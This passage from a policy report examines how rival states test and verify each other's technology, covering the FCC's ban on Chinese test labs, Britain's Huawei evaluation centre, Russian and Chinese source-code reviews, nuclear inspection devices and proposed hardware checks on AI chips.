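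The FCC also complains that US law does not reach far enough abroad. It can compel an American laboratory to answer its questions, but it says that companies in countries without agreements have used the protections of the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering legal documents abroad, to escape responsibility for repeated violations.

The remaining argument is about fairness. Carr (2026) complained in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that more than 75% of testing took place in countries that "refuse any reciprocal agreement" with the United States, and said that a country wanting recognition for its laboratories should sign one. He also hoped the change would bring testing work back to America. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the ban, arguing that without an agreement, the United States had less oversight of laboratories in China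 and Hong Kong, and American laboratories had less access to those markets (FDD, 2026).

Fairness and trade probably explain much of the move from the 2025 rule to the full ban. The FCC had already excluded the laboratories it considered most dangerous, and some of the testing companies that asked for tougher rules would gain business from them. But the security concerns may be sincere, since a privately owned laboratory in China must also obey Chinese law.

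### China's offer of talks and its countermeasures

China's commerce ministry demanded on 30 October that the United States revoke the ban. It said China had proposed talks on a bilateral mutual recognition agreement several times, but the American attitude had been "extremely passive and negative" (translated in Global Times, *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs*, 2026). The ministry's account is hard to reconcile with Carr's complaint that such countries refuse to sign.

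It is unclear when China made these proposals, or whether they would have let American laboratories test products for the Chinese market. The FCC could not have accepted them on its own, because the US Trade Representative usually negotiates such agreements. The FCC has therefore set a condition that China can meet only if another US agency cooperates. Even so, a bilateral agreement would need only two governments to consent, whereas China could join the CCRA only if every existing member agreed.

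The ministry also argued that the ban would raise testing costs, delay products and hurt American companies and consumers. This is plausible, at least for the first few years, because little of the testing now takes place outside China.

China had already retaliated against earlier American restrictions. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) describes a package that China announced on 5 August in response to measures by the FCC and the US Department of Homeland Security. Two parts of the package directly affected testing and certification.

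One concerned China Compulsory Certification (CCC), a market approval system that covers 106 types of product and is separate from the cybersecurity regimes described earlier. Inspectors continue to visit the factory after a product is certified. Chinese certification bodies could delegate these visits to certification bodies in the United States until the Chinese regulator suspended the arrangement with immediate effect, according to 每经网's *我国CCC认证指定机构暂停委托在美认证机构实施工厂跟踪检查* (2026). The American bodies had been inspecting factories for a Chinese certifier, so China was not withdrawing recognition from American certificates. DIGITIMES's *China halts US-based factory audits for CCC certification amid raging tech feud* (2026) nevertheless called the suspension a new front in the technology conflict.

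The other was a sanction on Compliance Testing LLC, an American testing company. The ministry accused it of helping the FCC take measures that endangered China's sovereignty and security. Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026) reports that people and organisations in China may no longer do business with the company under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It is unclear what help the company had given.

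After the October vote, the ministry threatened further measures but said it was still open to talks. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced negotiations, and China does not appear to have carried out its threat. The ban does not take effect until December 2028, so there is still time for an agreement.

### A Shanghai laboratory with American accreditation

Laboratories in rival states had obtained accreditation more easily than government recognition. The FCC relied on three American accreditation bodies, including A2LA, a private organisation, to check laboratories in China. The FCC also allowed the other two, one of which belongs to NIST, to accredit laboratories in Russia.

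A2LA has also accredited a laboratory in Shanghai to evaluate the security of IT products by Common Criteria methods, according to the laboratory's owner, the Spanish testing company Applus+ Laboratories. Staff there can examine a customer's product and help the customer prepare before the company's laboratories in Madrid or Barcelona carry out the official evaluation. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre issues the certificate. Applus+ names the chipmaker Tongxin Microelectronics among its customers. It is unclear whether the accreditation is still in force.

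A Chinese maker can therefore find and fix problems at a laboratory close to home that an American organisation has judged competent, then apply for a certificate that the United States must recognise up to EAL2. The FCC's ban does not prevent this because it covers only testing for FCC approval. A similar ban on security evaluations would, even though the laboratory's owner is Spanish.

The arrangement works partly because it requires little of each participant. A2LA checks the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories. The FCC notes that accreditation bodies do not consider national security, so A2LA's approval, like an audit under the CCRA, is evidence of competence only. The Spanish certification body need not decide whether Chinese intelligence could influence the staff in Shanghai, because the official evaluation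 takes place in Spain.

Two rivals could use accreditation in the same limited way. If each let the other's accreditation body inspect its laboratories, they could at least agree on which laboratories had the skill to attack a root of trust.

### How far the dispute applies to AI chips

The ban itself will probably have little effect on AI servers, because makers of many devices without a radio transmitter can declare compliance without using a recognised laboratory. In April the FCC chose not to tighten this procedure.

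The worry about confidential designs would be more serious for a governance feature. A phone's design loses much of its secrecy once the phone is on sale, but a root of trust's design stays sensitive as long as the chips are in use. The FCC is unwilling to let laboratories in China see unreleased phones, so the US government would presumably be even more reluctant to show them the parts of an American chip that protect its location key.

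Legal reach would also remain a problem. Existing recognition agreements partly address it by letting the United States challenge the competence of a partner's certification body and withdraw recognition. An AI agreement could contain a similar procedure, perhaps with a right to question the examiners and inspect their records. This would be hard to enforce, because neither state could compel witnesses in the other.

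Anyone with the right equipment can check a laboratory's results by buying a phone and repeating the radio measurements, and certification bodies already have to retest samples of the products they approve. The United States refused Chinese tests even though it could check them this easily, which is discouraging for mutual recognition between rivals. But it had also relied on Chinese laboratories for years despite distrusting their government. Rivals might similarly accept each other's results for the parts of a governance feature that are easy to retest, such as the minimum signing time, though probably not for resistance to key extraction.

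The commercial side of the quarrel matters less for an AI agreement, which would not depend on which country's laboratories earned the fees. Reciprocity would still matter, because Beijing would want equivalent rights in the United States if American engineers could examine chips in China. A ban based on location would also be impractical. The FCC can require makers to send new phones to a laboratory in another country, but inspectors checking for altered chips in a Chinese data centre would have to do at least some of their work there.

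The FCC recognised Chinese laboratories by its own decision, without promising China anything, so it could end that recognition with another vote. An agreement could make withdrawal harder by requiring notice and a chance to answer complaints. It should also protect examiners from sanctions like those China imposed on Compliance Testing. A review company has a strong reason not to report a weakness in a Chinese chip if it expects to lose all its business in China for doing so.

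## Governments that examined a rival's products themselves

A state that distrusts foreign certificates and laboratories can ask to have its own people examine a rival's products. The United Kingdom did this with Huawei's telecoms equipment for more than a decade, and Russia and China have both inspected the source code of American software. The makers agreed because they wanted to sell in those markets. In each case the examiners could gain confidence in a product but also learn how to attack its other users.

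### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei became a prominent supplier in Britain in 2004, when it won part of a major upgrade of BT's network. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre looked for weaknesses in Huawei equipment that British telecoms companies used or planned to use.

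Huawei owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), paid for it and employed its staff. But GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, vetted everyone who worked there. Staff had to be British nationals with the same level of security clearance as intelligence officers. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, the centre's managing director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

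In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee warned of the risk of Huawei "effectively policing themselves" and wanted GCHQ to run the centre, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit* (2013). The committee also asked why the centre was only then nearing full operation, more than seven years after BT awarded its contract. The UK Government (2013) replied that no complex system is invulnerable and that what matters is how people manage the risks.

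The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, concluded that the centre's staff should remain Huawei employees. As employees, they had full access to the company's products, source code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders. AI accelerators also contain designs licensed from other companies, so an agreement between rival states would probably face the same obstacle.

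The review instead strengthened GCHQ's control. GCHQ would lead in appointing senior staff, and a new Oversight Board would report on the centre every year. A GCHQ official chaired the board and had the final say in disagreements, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei, government departments and British telecoms companies. GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), judged the centre's technical competence and approved its programme of work.

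The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. The first audit found no major concerns, although Huawei's British managers had been setting bonuses for the centre's staff without consulting the centre's managers. The centre's managers then began reviewing the bonuses before Huawei paid them.

### What the board found

The centre carried out product evaluations, which tested a piece of equipment on its own, and solution evaluations, which tested equipment in a copy of a particular company's network. The table shows how many of each it completed in the years for which both figures are available.

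| Year of work | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 4 | Risks to national security sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Only limited assurance, and no material progress by Huawei |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Only limited assurance, and limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | Progress on specific problems, but no overall improvement in software quality |

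The early reports were fairly favourable. In its report on 2015, the Oversight Board noted that Huawei's code was improving but still fell short of good industry practice. In its 2017 report, the board again concluded that the risks were sufficiently mitigated.

The board's *Annual Report 2018* lowered this to "limited assurance" for two main reasons. The centre could not show that the code it read matched the code running in British networks. Many Huawei products also relied on another company's operating system, whose existing long-term support would end in 2020, often before the products reached the end of their lives.

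The board's *Annual Report 2019* compares an older and a newer version of the software in Huawei's 4G base stations. The older version contained 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, from four releases. The newer one contained six copies, but it still appeared to include code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

Huawei's rules required programmers to use functions that check whether data will fit into the memory set aside for it. The centre also found that some of the code used the names of these safe functions but redefined them to call unsafe ones. A reviewer who only searched for the names would have concluded that the programmers had followed the rules. The board suggested that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

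The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British telecoms companies in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC believed the defects came from poor engineering, not from interference by the Chinese state. This seems the most likely explanation for the majority of them, since so many were basic mistakes. But a deliberate flaw would be easy to hide among hundreds of accidental ones, and the centre's findings could not rule one out.

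Huawei's executives on the board endorsed all of this, since every member agreed to every report. The board also decided that none of the reports needed a confidential annex. A process in which the maker takes part can therefore still produce critical findings, at least when the examining government has the final say and the maker wants to keep its customers.

### From source code to the software in use

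Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which machines run. HCSEC read source code in Banbury, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. If those binaries did not match the source code, Huawei could have shown the centre harmless code and shipped something else.

In 2011 the centre first tried to build the software in Banbury from the source code and compare the result with Huawei's binary, but it ran into a series of problems.

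1. It did not have all the source code. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts needed for the features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished delivering it the following year.
2. It could not recreate the conditions in which Huawei built the software. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds and other source code, some of it irrelevant. These could affect the result without appearing in the code the centre had received.
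3. Some of Huawei's compilers were unpredictable. They could produce different binaries from the same source code, or change how they optimised it according to settings on the computer.
4. Version numbers were unreliable. Two components with the same number could differ significantly, so the centre could not be sure that it was using the same ingredients as Huawei.

Huawei and the centre tried to fix these problems for four products. By mid-2018 they could repeatedly build one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, from its source code. But British companies could not install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks could not accommodate. After seven years, the centre still had not matched any product in use to its source code.

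By the end of 2019, however, the centre had verified eight builds, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei also promised to make such checks possible for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei still treated the matching as a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of its build process.

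The centre's work was harder because it had to examine several versions of the same software. In 2019 four British companies were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software. Huawei said they belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this and so could not rely on examinations of Huawei products abroad.

HCSEC also set itself an easier test than an AI agreement might need. It wanted the two binaries to be equivalent, meaning that any differences between them could be explained. The two-reviewer arrangement suggested for S.A.F.E. compares hashes, so it would need identical builds.

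This should be much easier for a small root of trust than for a base station, especially if the maker plans for it from the start. Huawei was trying to repair build processes that had developed over many years. But even a perfect match would only show that the examiners had read the right code, and they could still have missed something in it.

### The centre after the 5G ban

In January 2020 the British government decided to allow Huawei a limited role in 5G networks. In May the United States tightened its export rules to stop chip factories abroad from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. On 14 July the British government reversed its decision and told telecoms companies to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

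The official reason was that Huawei would have to redesign its products around different chips, and the NCSC doubted that it and HCSEC could provide enough assurance about some of the new versions. HCSEC had already begun to look at redesigned products in late 2019, and expected to need more staff and skills to examine hardware. The US had also been pressing the UK to exclude Huawei, so the technical argument may not have been the only reason.

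American sanctions also delayed some of the centre's purchases of testing tools. Because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, it was on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company, still indirectly owned by Huawei but not on the list. A laboratory that examined Chinese AI chips could easily have the same problem, since much of the best equipment for probing chips is American or contains American parts.

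The centre stayed open after the ban. The board's *Annual Report 2021* explains that the NCSC considered the centre's work essential as long as British networks contained Huawei equipment. The centre completed 29 evaluations in 2020 despite the pandemic, and Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year.

But the board expected companies to submit far fewer new products. It also complained that a contractual issue, caused by uncertainty about a new telecoms security law, had in practice limited which products the NCSC could examine, and it insisted that the NCSC must be free to choose. Huawei perhaps had less reason to cooperate once it was losing the market for which it had opened its code. It is unclear whether the board has published any report since June 2021, or how much work the centre still does.

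### Russian reviews of Western software

Russia made source-code reviews a condition of selling certain security products there, particularly to the state. The agencies mainly responsible were the FSB, which is the domestic security service, and FSTEC, a defence agency that certifies products for protecting sensitive information. They said they were looking for back doors. Reuters reported in June 2017 that Cisco, IBM, SAP and others had agreed to reviews. FSTEC reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the next three years.

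In 2016 the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) let Echelon, a private Russian laboratory working for FSTEC, examine the source code of ArcSight so that HPE could sell the product to the Russian public sector. ArcSight collects records from across a computer network and alerts staff to signs of an attack. The Pentagon used it to protect many of its networks. Reuters reported the review in October 2017.

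HPE said that Echelon's staff read the code under close supervision at an HPE research centre outside Russia, and that no code left the building. The company also said the review found no back doors.

Former ArcSight employees and former US intelligence officials told Reuters that the review could still have helped Russia. A reviewer who noticed a flaw might learn how to stop the system from raising an alert during an attack on the Pentagon. Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, said he had to report any vulnerabilities to the Russian government, but that he told the maker first and asked its permission. Reuters found no attack that resulted from such a review.

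The Pentagon apparently could not have known about the review, because its contracts did not require HPE to disclose it. Congress addressed this in section 1655 of the defence bill that became law in August 2018. The Defense Department may not use newly bought information technology unless the supplier discloses certain foreign reviews of its code. These include reviews by governments that the department has listed as cyber threats, if the product is one the department uses or plans to use. Suppliers must also disclose such reviews from the five years before the law took effect, which would include the ArcSight review.

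The law lets the Pentagon consider the risk of a foreign review and demand precautions before it buys, but does not forbid such reviews. It has been slow to take full effect because the Pentagon did not propose detailed contracting rules until November 2024. An American chipmaker that opened its code to China under an AI agreement might have to report this to the Pentagon, even though its own government had asked it to open the code.

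Some companies withdrew before the law required anything. Symantec had refused further Russian reviews because it thought the laboratory was not independent enough of the government. Micro Focus, a British company that bought ArcSight in 2017, said it would restrict reviews by high-risk governments and require its chief executive to approve them.

### Microsoft's agreement with China

In February 2003 Microsoft signed a source-code agreement with CNITSEC, the evaluation centre that foreign researchers link to China's Ministry of State Security. Microsoft's Government Security Program had many member governments, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Members could read Windows source code through a secure online connection and visit Microsoft's headquarters to talk to its engineers. In 2016 Microsoft opened a centre in Beijing where officials could examine its products.

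*Fortune* reported in 2007 that members could also replace parts of Windows, including the encryption, with their own software. This option may have reassured Beijing more than reading the code did, because a government does not need to trust a component it has replaced. Replacement would not work for a location feature, though, because the state receiving the reports could not trust a component that the host alone had chosen.

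The access did not settle China's doubts about Windows. In May 2014 the government's procurement agency excluded Windows 8 from a large purchase of computers, and Chinese policy has since favoured domestic operating systems. Microsoft's motive was partly commercial, and the agreement probably helped it keep selling to the Chinese state for some years.

American officials worried about what China might learn. In a June 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, the State Department reported that Topsec, a Chinese security company with links to CNITSEC, had employed a well-known hacker. It warned that the Chinese government might be using such companies to strengthen its ability to attack foreign networks. The cable did not show that anyone had used Microsoft's source code in an attack.

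### What the safeguards could protect

The three arrangements placed different limits on the people reading the code.

| | Huawei in Britain | HPE and Russia | Microsoft and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Huawei employees whom GCHQ had vetted | A private Russian laboratory | CNITSEC |
| Place | A secure building that both Huawei and the British government had approved | HPE's research centre outside Russia | A secure online connection, Microsoft's headquarters and later its Beijing centre |
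| Main limits | Confidentiality rules and a secure site | Supervision and a ban on removing code | Microsoft controlled the access |
| Freedom to test | Extensive, including building the software and running the centre's own tools | Unclear | Limited |

Supervised rooms and bans on copying seem to have worked reasonably well against the theft of code. There is no well-known case of a competitor obtaining a product's code through one of these reviews. The safeguards do much less to stop reviewers from leaving with knowledge of flaws. A supervisor cannot tell what a reviewer has noticed, and the reviewer may need to remember only that one function does not check the length of a message.

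Strict limits on a review also reduce the confidence it can provide. HCSEC's analysts said they could not have examined such large products effectively without automated tools to scan all the code. They also needed a complete copy of the code and the build tools to check the binaries. A visitor who may only read code on a screen in the maker's office can neither scan it with such tools nor check the binaries, and would have to trust that the maker was showing the genuine code.

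Another safeguard is a duty to report flaws to the maker, which both HCSEC and Echelon said they had. From 2012 HCSEC normally told the NCSC, the affected British companies and Huawei at the same time. But if a flaw was of national importance, it could delay giving Huawei the details so that British networks could protect themselves first, and it did this in 2019. For a while, a branch of British intelligence knew about a serious flaw that Huawei could not yet fix for its customers elsewhere. Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013.

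Nobody has publicly traced an attack to any of these three arrangements. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims might never discover an attack, and an intelligence agency would not reveal how it had found a flaw. The agency could also have found the same flaw by studying the finished product.

Through HCSEC, Britain was examining equipment used in its own networks, so it usually wanted Huawei to fix every flaw. Under an AI agreement, as under the two-reviewer arrangement for S.A.F.E., a state might instead keep quiet about a flaw that helped it to cheat or spy.

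Makers could limit the damage by using a separate root of trust, with its own firmware, in the chips that an agreement covers. A reviewer who found a flaw in it would then learn less about the chips in the other state's military or private data centres. This would cost more and would work only if the two designs really differed, since the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws each spread through a library that many products shared.

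## Equipment examined by both sides, from nuclear inspection to AI chips

The examiners in Britain, Russia and China studied products that a foreign company had already designed. Rival states could instead design inspection equipment together, and each could take copies of it apart. Scientists have worked on such equipment for nuclear warheads since the early 1990s, and several research groups now propose similar equipment for AI chips.

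### A detector that both sides must trust

Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its warheads. The state (the host) declares that a sealed container holds a warhead, and inspectors from the other side want to confirm it. A radiation detector could help, because plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. But the full readings would also reveal the amount and arrangement of the material in the warhead, which every nuclear power keeps secret.

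The host therefore needs to know that the detector leaks nothing, and arms-control specialists call this check "certification". Earlier sections used the word differently, to mean a certification body vouching for a product to its buyers. The inspectors need to know that the equipment is genuine and reports accurately, and specialists call their check "authentication". A governance feature in an AI chip raises the same two concerns.

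The usual solution is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that processes the readings out of sight and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The device either tests for an agreed attribute, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compares the readings with a template, an earlier measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Templates allow quicker measurements with simpler detectors, but someone has to store the template, which is itself secret.

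An information barrier protects the host by leaving the inspectors very little to check. The host might have built in a hidden switch that makes the device work correctly during tests but show a false green light during the real inspection. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warned that performance tests will not detect such a switch. Each side also wants to be the last to examine the device in private before it is used. The inspectors cannot take the device home after the inspection because it may still contain secrets about the warhead it measured.

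### What the nuclear projects achieved

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. According to the IAEA (2001), they wanted a new system for verifying material that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes. American researchers built a device that measured six attributes, with four computers collecting the data and a fifth combining them. The three parties also drafted a model legal agreement, but Shea noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that none of them had made a legal commitment.

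They never put the system into use. By late 2002, new administrations in Washington and Moscow had decided to end the work, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament. Scientists nevertheless kept developing the method and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

Britain and Norway, which are allies, began a similar project in 2007. In 2009 they built two prototypes to a shared design, one in each country, according to the UK government (2012). These checked for cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for weapons material. A later version tested whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium exceeded an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, after which the team improved the device's accuracy. By 2015 it could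 identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the team was still working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object in a working facility.

An exercise in December 2010 showed that inspectors also need to understand the place where they use a device. Norwegians played inspectors from Luvania visiting a weapons laboratory in Torland, both fictional countries. The British hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might remove material, worried that the host could fool the detector, and left without a suitable inspection plan.

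Data centres should be easier to inspect. In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that visitors are very unlikely to learn sensitive information just by looking at the building and its equipment. But inspectors would need to know how the equipment was connected, and a host that refused to tell them could make even a perfect monitoring device useless.

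Opinions differ on how much the nuclear work proved. VCDNP quotes one expert's view that the Trilateral Initiative showed the IAEA could verify even classified material without seeing secrets. Kütt and Glaser (2019) applied a higher standard in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. They concluded that in almost thirty years of research, no device had both been accepted by the host for measuring classified items and given inspectors high confidence in the result. Both views can be right, because a device can keep the host's secrets without convincing a suspicious inspector that its result is genuine.

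### An inspection device with a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser blamed the impasse on a lack of trust in the electronics, so they built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502's circuits and built a working copy from individual transistors, so outsiders understand it unusually well.

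The prototype consists of an Apple IIe computer, a standard detector and two circuit cards with published designs. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy bands and compares each band with the template by computing

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T,

where M is the measured count in a band, T is the template's count, and Σ means adding up the results for all 12 bands. For example, if T is 20,000 and M is 20,600, that band contributes 18, whereas random variation would typically contribute about 2. The object passes if the total is below a limit that the two sides have negotiated. At a typical count rate, a measurement takes two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser tested the device with small radioactive sources, not a warhead.

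Their case for trusting the processor rests on its age as well as its simplicity. Anyone in the 1970s is unlikely to have planted a back door to defeat an inspection device designed decades later. But manufacturers still produce the 6502, so inspectors would have to make sure they had an old one. They would also need to check other parts of the prototype, such as its ready-made power supply.

A processor this simple could perhaps record the readings of a power meter in a data centre. It could not verify location, because it would probably need several seconds to compute a modern signature. Each second adds 150,000 km to the distance limit, nearly four times the Earth's circumference.

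### Choosing copies at random

Random selection is one way to avoid the dispute over who examines the device last. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes a procedure developed at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host examines several finished copies and satisfies itself that they leak nothing.
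3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home.
4. They take the home copies apart and compare them with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together, then use it.

The host has examined every copy, so it can safely let the inspectors use any of them. The inspectors never take apart the copy they use, but the host could not have known which one they would choose.

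Suppose the inspectors choose at random one of ten copies to use and another to take home. The host gets away with cheating only if the copy they use is altered and the one they take home is not. Its best strategy is to alter five, which succeeds 28% of the time. If the inspectors take three home, the host does best by altering two, and its chance of success falls to 13%.

The same idea works for large numbers of chips. Suppose a data centre has N chips, the host has altered k of them, and inspectors choose n at random to take apart. The probability that they find at least one altered chip is

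P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered chips. If the host has altered 10 of 1,000 chips, taking 100 apart finds at least one with a probability of 65%, and taking 300 apart raises this to 97%.

These figures assume that examining an altered chip always reveals the change. The table shows what happens if it does not.

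| Chips taken apart | Examination always works | Examination finds half of altered chips, independently | 50% chance that the method can detect this kind of change at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 40% | 33% |
| 300 | 97% | 80% | 49% |

The last column is probably the more realistic of the two pessimistic cases, because a rival would make the same alteration to every chip. If the microscope cannot reveal the alteration in one chip, examining another 200 will not help.

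The usefulness of random inspection also depends on how many chips a host must alter to gain an advantage. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors who want a 95% chance of finding one of 1,000 altered chips need to take apart about 300. If the host has altered only ten, they must take apart about 26,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100 chip. At that price, the first inspection would destroy $9 million worth of chips and the second nearly $780 million. Random selection is therefore practical against a large secret training run, which would need many altered chips. It is much less useful where a single altered chip is enough, for example to copy a valuable AI model out of a protected system.

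MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both states want the agreement to succeed. They warn that guarding the chosen copies can be expensive and that specialists do not yet understand the practical details well. In an AI agreement, the devices might stay in the host's data centre for years after the selection, so the inspectors would also need seals or cameras to show that nobody had swapped or opened them.

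### Taking a modern chip apart

Chipmakers and patent lawyers already examine chips by photographing one layer with an electron microscope, removing it and photographing the next. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could use this method to compare a chip with its published layout. The inspectors would then have to check that the layout matches the circuit design and that the design itself has no back door.

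Harack and colleagues are more doubtful. They know of no way to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip, and are unsure whether even destructive imaging could recover the whole design. They add that nobody can prove two such chips identical, so a clean sample does not guarantee that the rest are clean. If the imaging works, a large random sample partly answers this last objection by making altered chips unlikely, though it cannot rule them out.

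Taking chips apart is also slow. Some modern chips have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by examining a different layer on each of many copies. This would make a sample less likely to reveal an alteration. If a change showed in only one of 50 layers, examining 300 chips in this way would be equivalent to six complete examinations, and the chance of finding at least one of the ten altered chips in 1,000 would fall from 97% to about 6%. Most useful alterations would probably show in several layers, so the real figure should be higher.

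Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning only the part that matters, such as the root of trust. This is more promising, since experts could photograph a small block of circuits completely, but they would still have to rule out ways to bypass it in the rest of the accelerator.

### Flexible guarantees built around the accelerator

The most ambitious AI proposal would add a small trusted computer, called a "guarantee processor", to every accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a flexHEG. The accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor would sit together in a tamper-proof enclosure, and all data going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor. This processor could sign reports about the chip's location or the amount of computing it had done, and the states could program it to block forbidden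 work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the keys and could permanently disable the accelerator.

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source and able to withstand attacks by governments. They are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early ones may be less secure. The guarantee processor could require new firmware every few months and stop the accelerator if the update did not arrive. This would fix flaws quickly, but would also let whoever controlled the updates switch off the other side's chips.

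Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe three ways in which states might come to trust the design.

The quickest approach is to adapt existing components, but commercial ones usually have weaker defences because their makers expect less capable attackers and rush to market. Open projects such as Caliptra would be a better starting point, though a suspicious state might still fear that they contain a subtle weakness like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG.

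The second is to design new components together and require a reason for every choice. An engineer who wanted to plant a weakness would then have to justify the design choice that creates it to the other side's engineers. Aarne and Petrie think this is especially important for the enclosure, because physical protection is a less mature science than cryptography and harder to verify mathematically.

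The third is to install two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock the accelerator whenever their outputs differ. Neither processor could then send a false report alone. Both sides would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it, although each bloc could build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the system's cost. However, if the foreign processor contained a hidden command to give a wrong answer, its maker could use that command to shut down the host's accelerator.

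A good design would also need honest factories. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc keep staff in the factories, that an independent party test every guarantee processor, and that buyers receive devices at random so that nobody can arrange to get a compromised batch. Examiners would also test about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly. If a factory had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of picking at least one would be

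1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For ten altered devices it would be only 1%, so protection against a small number would have to come mostly from the other precautions.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or layers, of checking how a state uses its AI chips:

- security features inside the chips;
- network taps, which record data passing between chips;
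- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues consider the first layer the most precise and the hardest to trust. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security. The United States and China might also distrust each other's chipmakers and data centre operators. A flaw in the silicon is usually permanent, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

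A separate monitoring device avoids some of these problems. Both sides could use the same simple, open design, and technicians could add it to accelerators already in use. It would not need the most advanced manufacturing, so an older factory could make it while both sides watched. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install such devices in as little as several months, whereas a new feature inside accelerators would take years to spread. The devices would also be cheaper to examine than accelerators. If each cost $200, inspectors could take 300 apart for $60,000.

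The design could also follow the nuclear information barriers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host scan the devices for additions, keep them off the internet and strictly limit the data they send out. A power sensor would be easier to test than a warhead detector in one respect. A realistic trial of the detector needs kilograms of plutonium, while engineers could test the sensor on any accelerator running a known program, although a hidden switch could still defeat the test.

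The main disadvantage of an outside device is that it has to infer what the chip is doing. If power readings were accurate to within 5%, a data centre with 100,000 chips might hide the work of 5,000. A network tap captures more, but it may have to handle between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte of data per second, so it would have to record random samples. Those samples would reveal little if the data were encrypted and the host kept the key. Tapping the fastest connections, those between individual accelerators, would require makers to redesign equipment that they now keep proprietary.

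Dedicated security devices have a poor record as well. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device built to protect keys) they had obtained. A separate device can be simpler than an accelerator and easier to replace, but its makers would still have to protect its keys from the owner.

A separate device for verifying location would prove only its own location. Inspectors would have to check that it was still attached to the accelerator, probably by examining seals. They could also count the accelerators while there, so the device would mainly be useful between visits. It would also need to respond to signals from landmarks over a network, which conflicts with the advice to keep monitoring devices offline.

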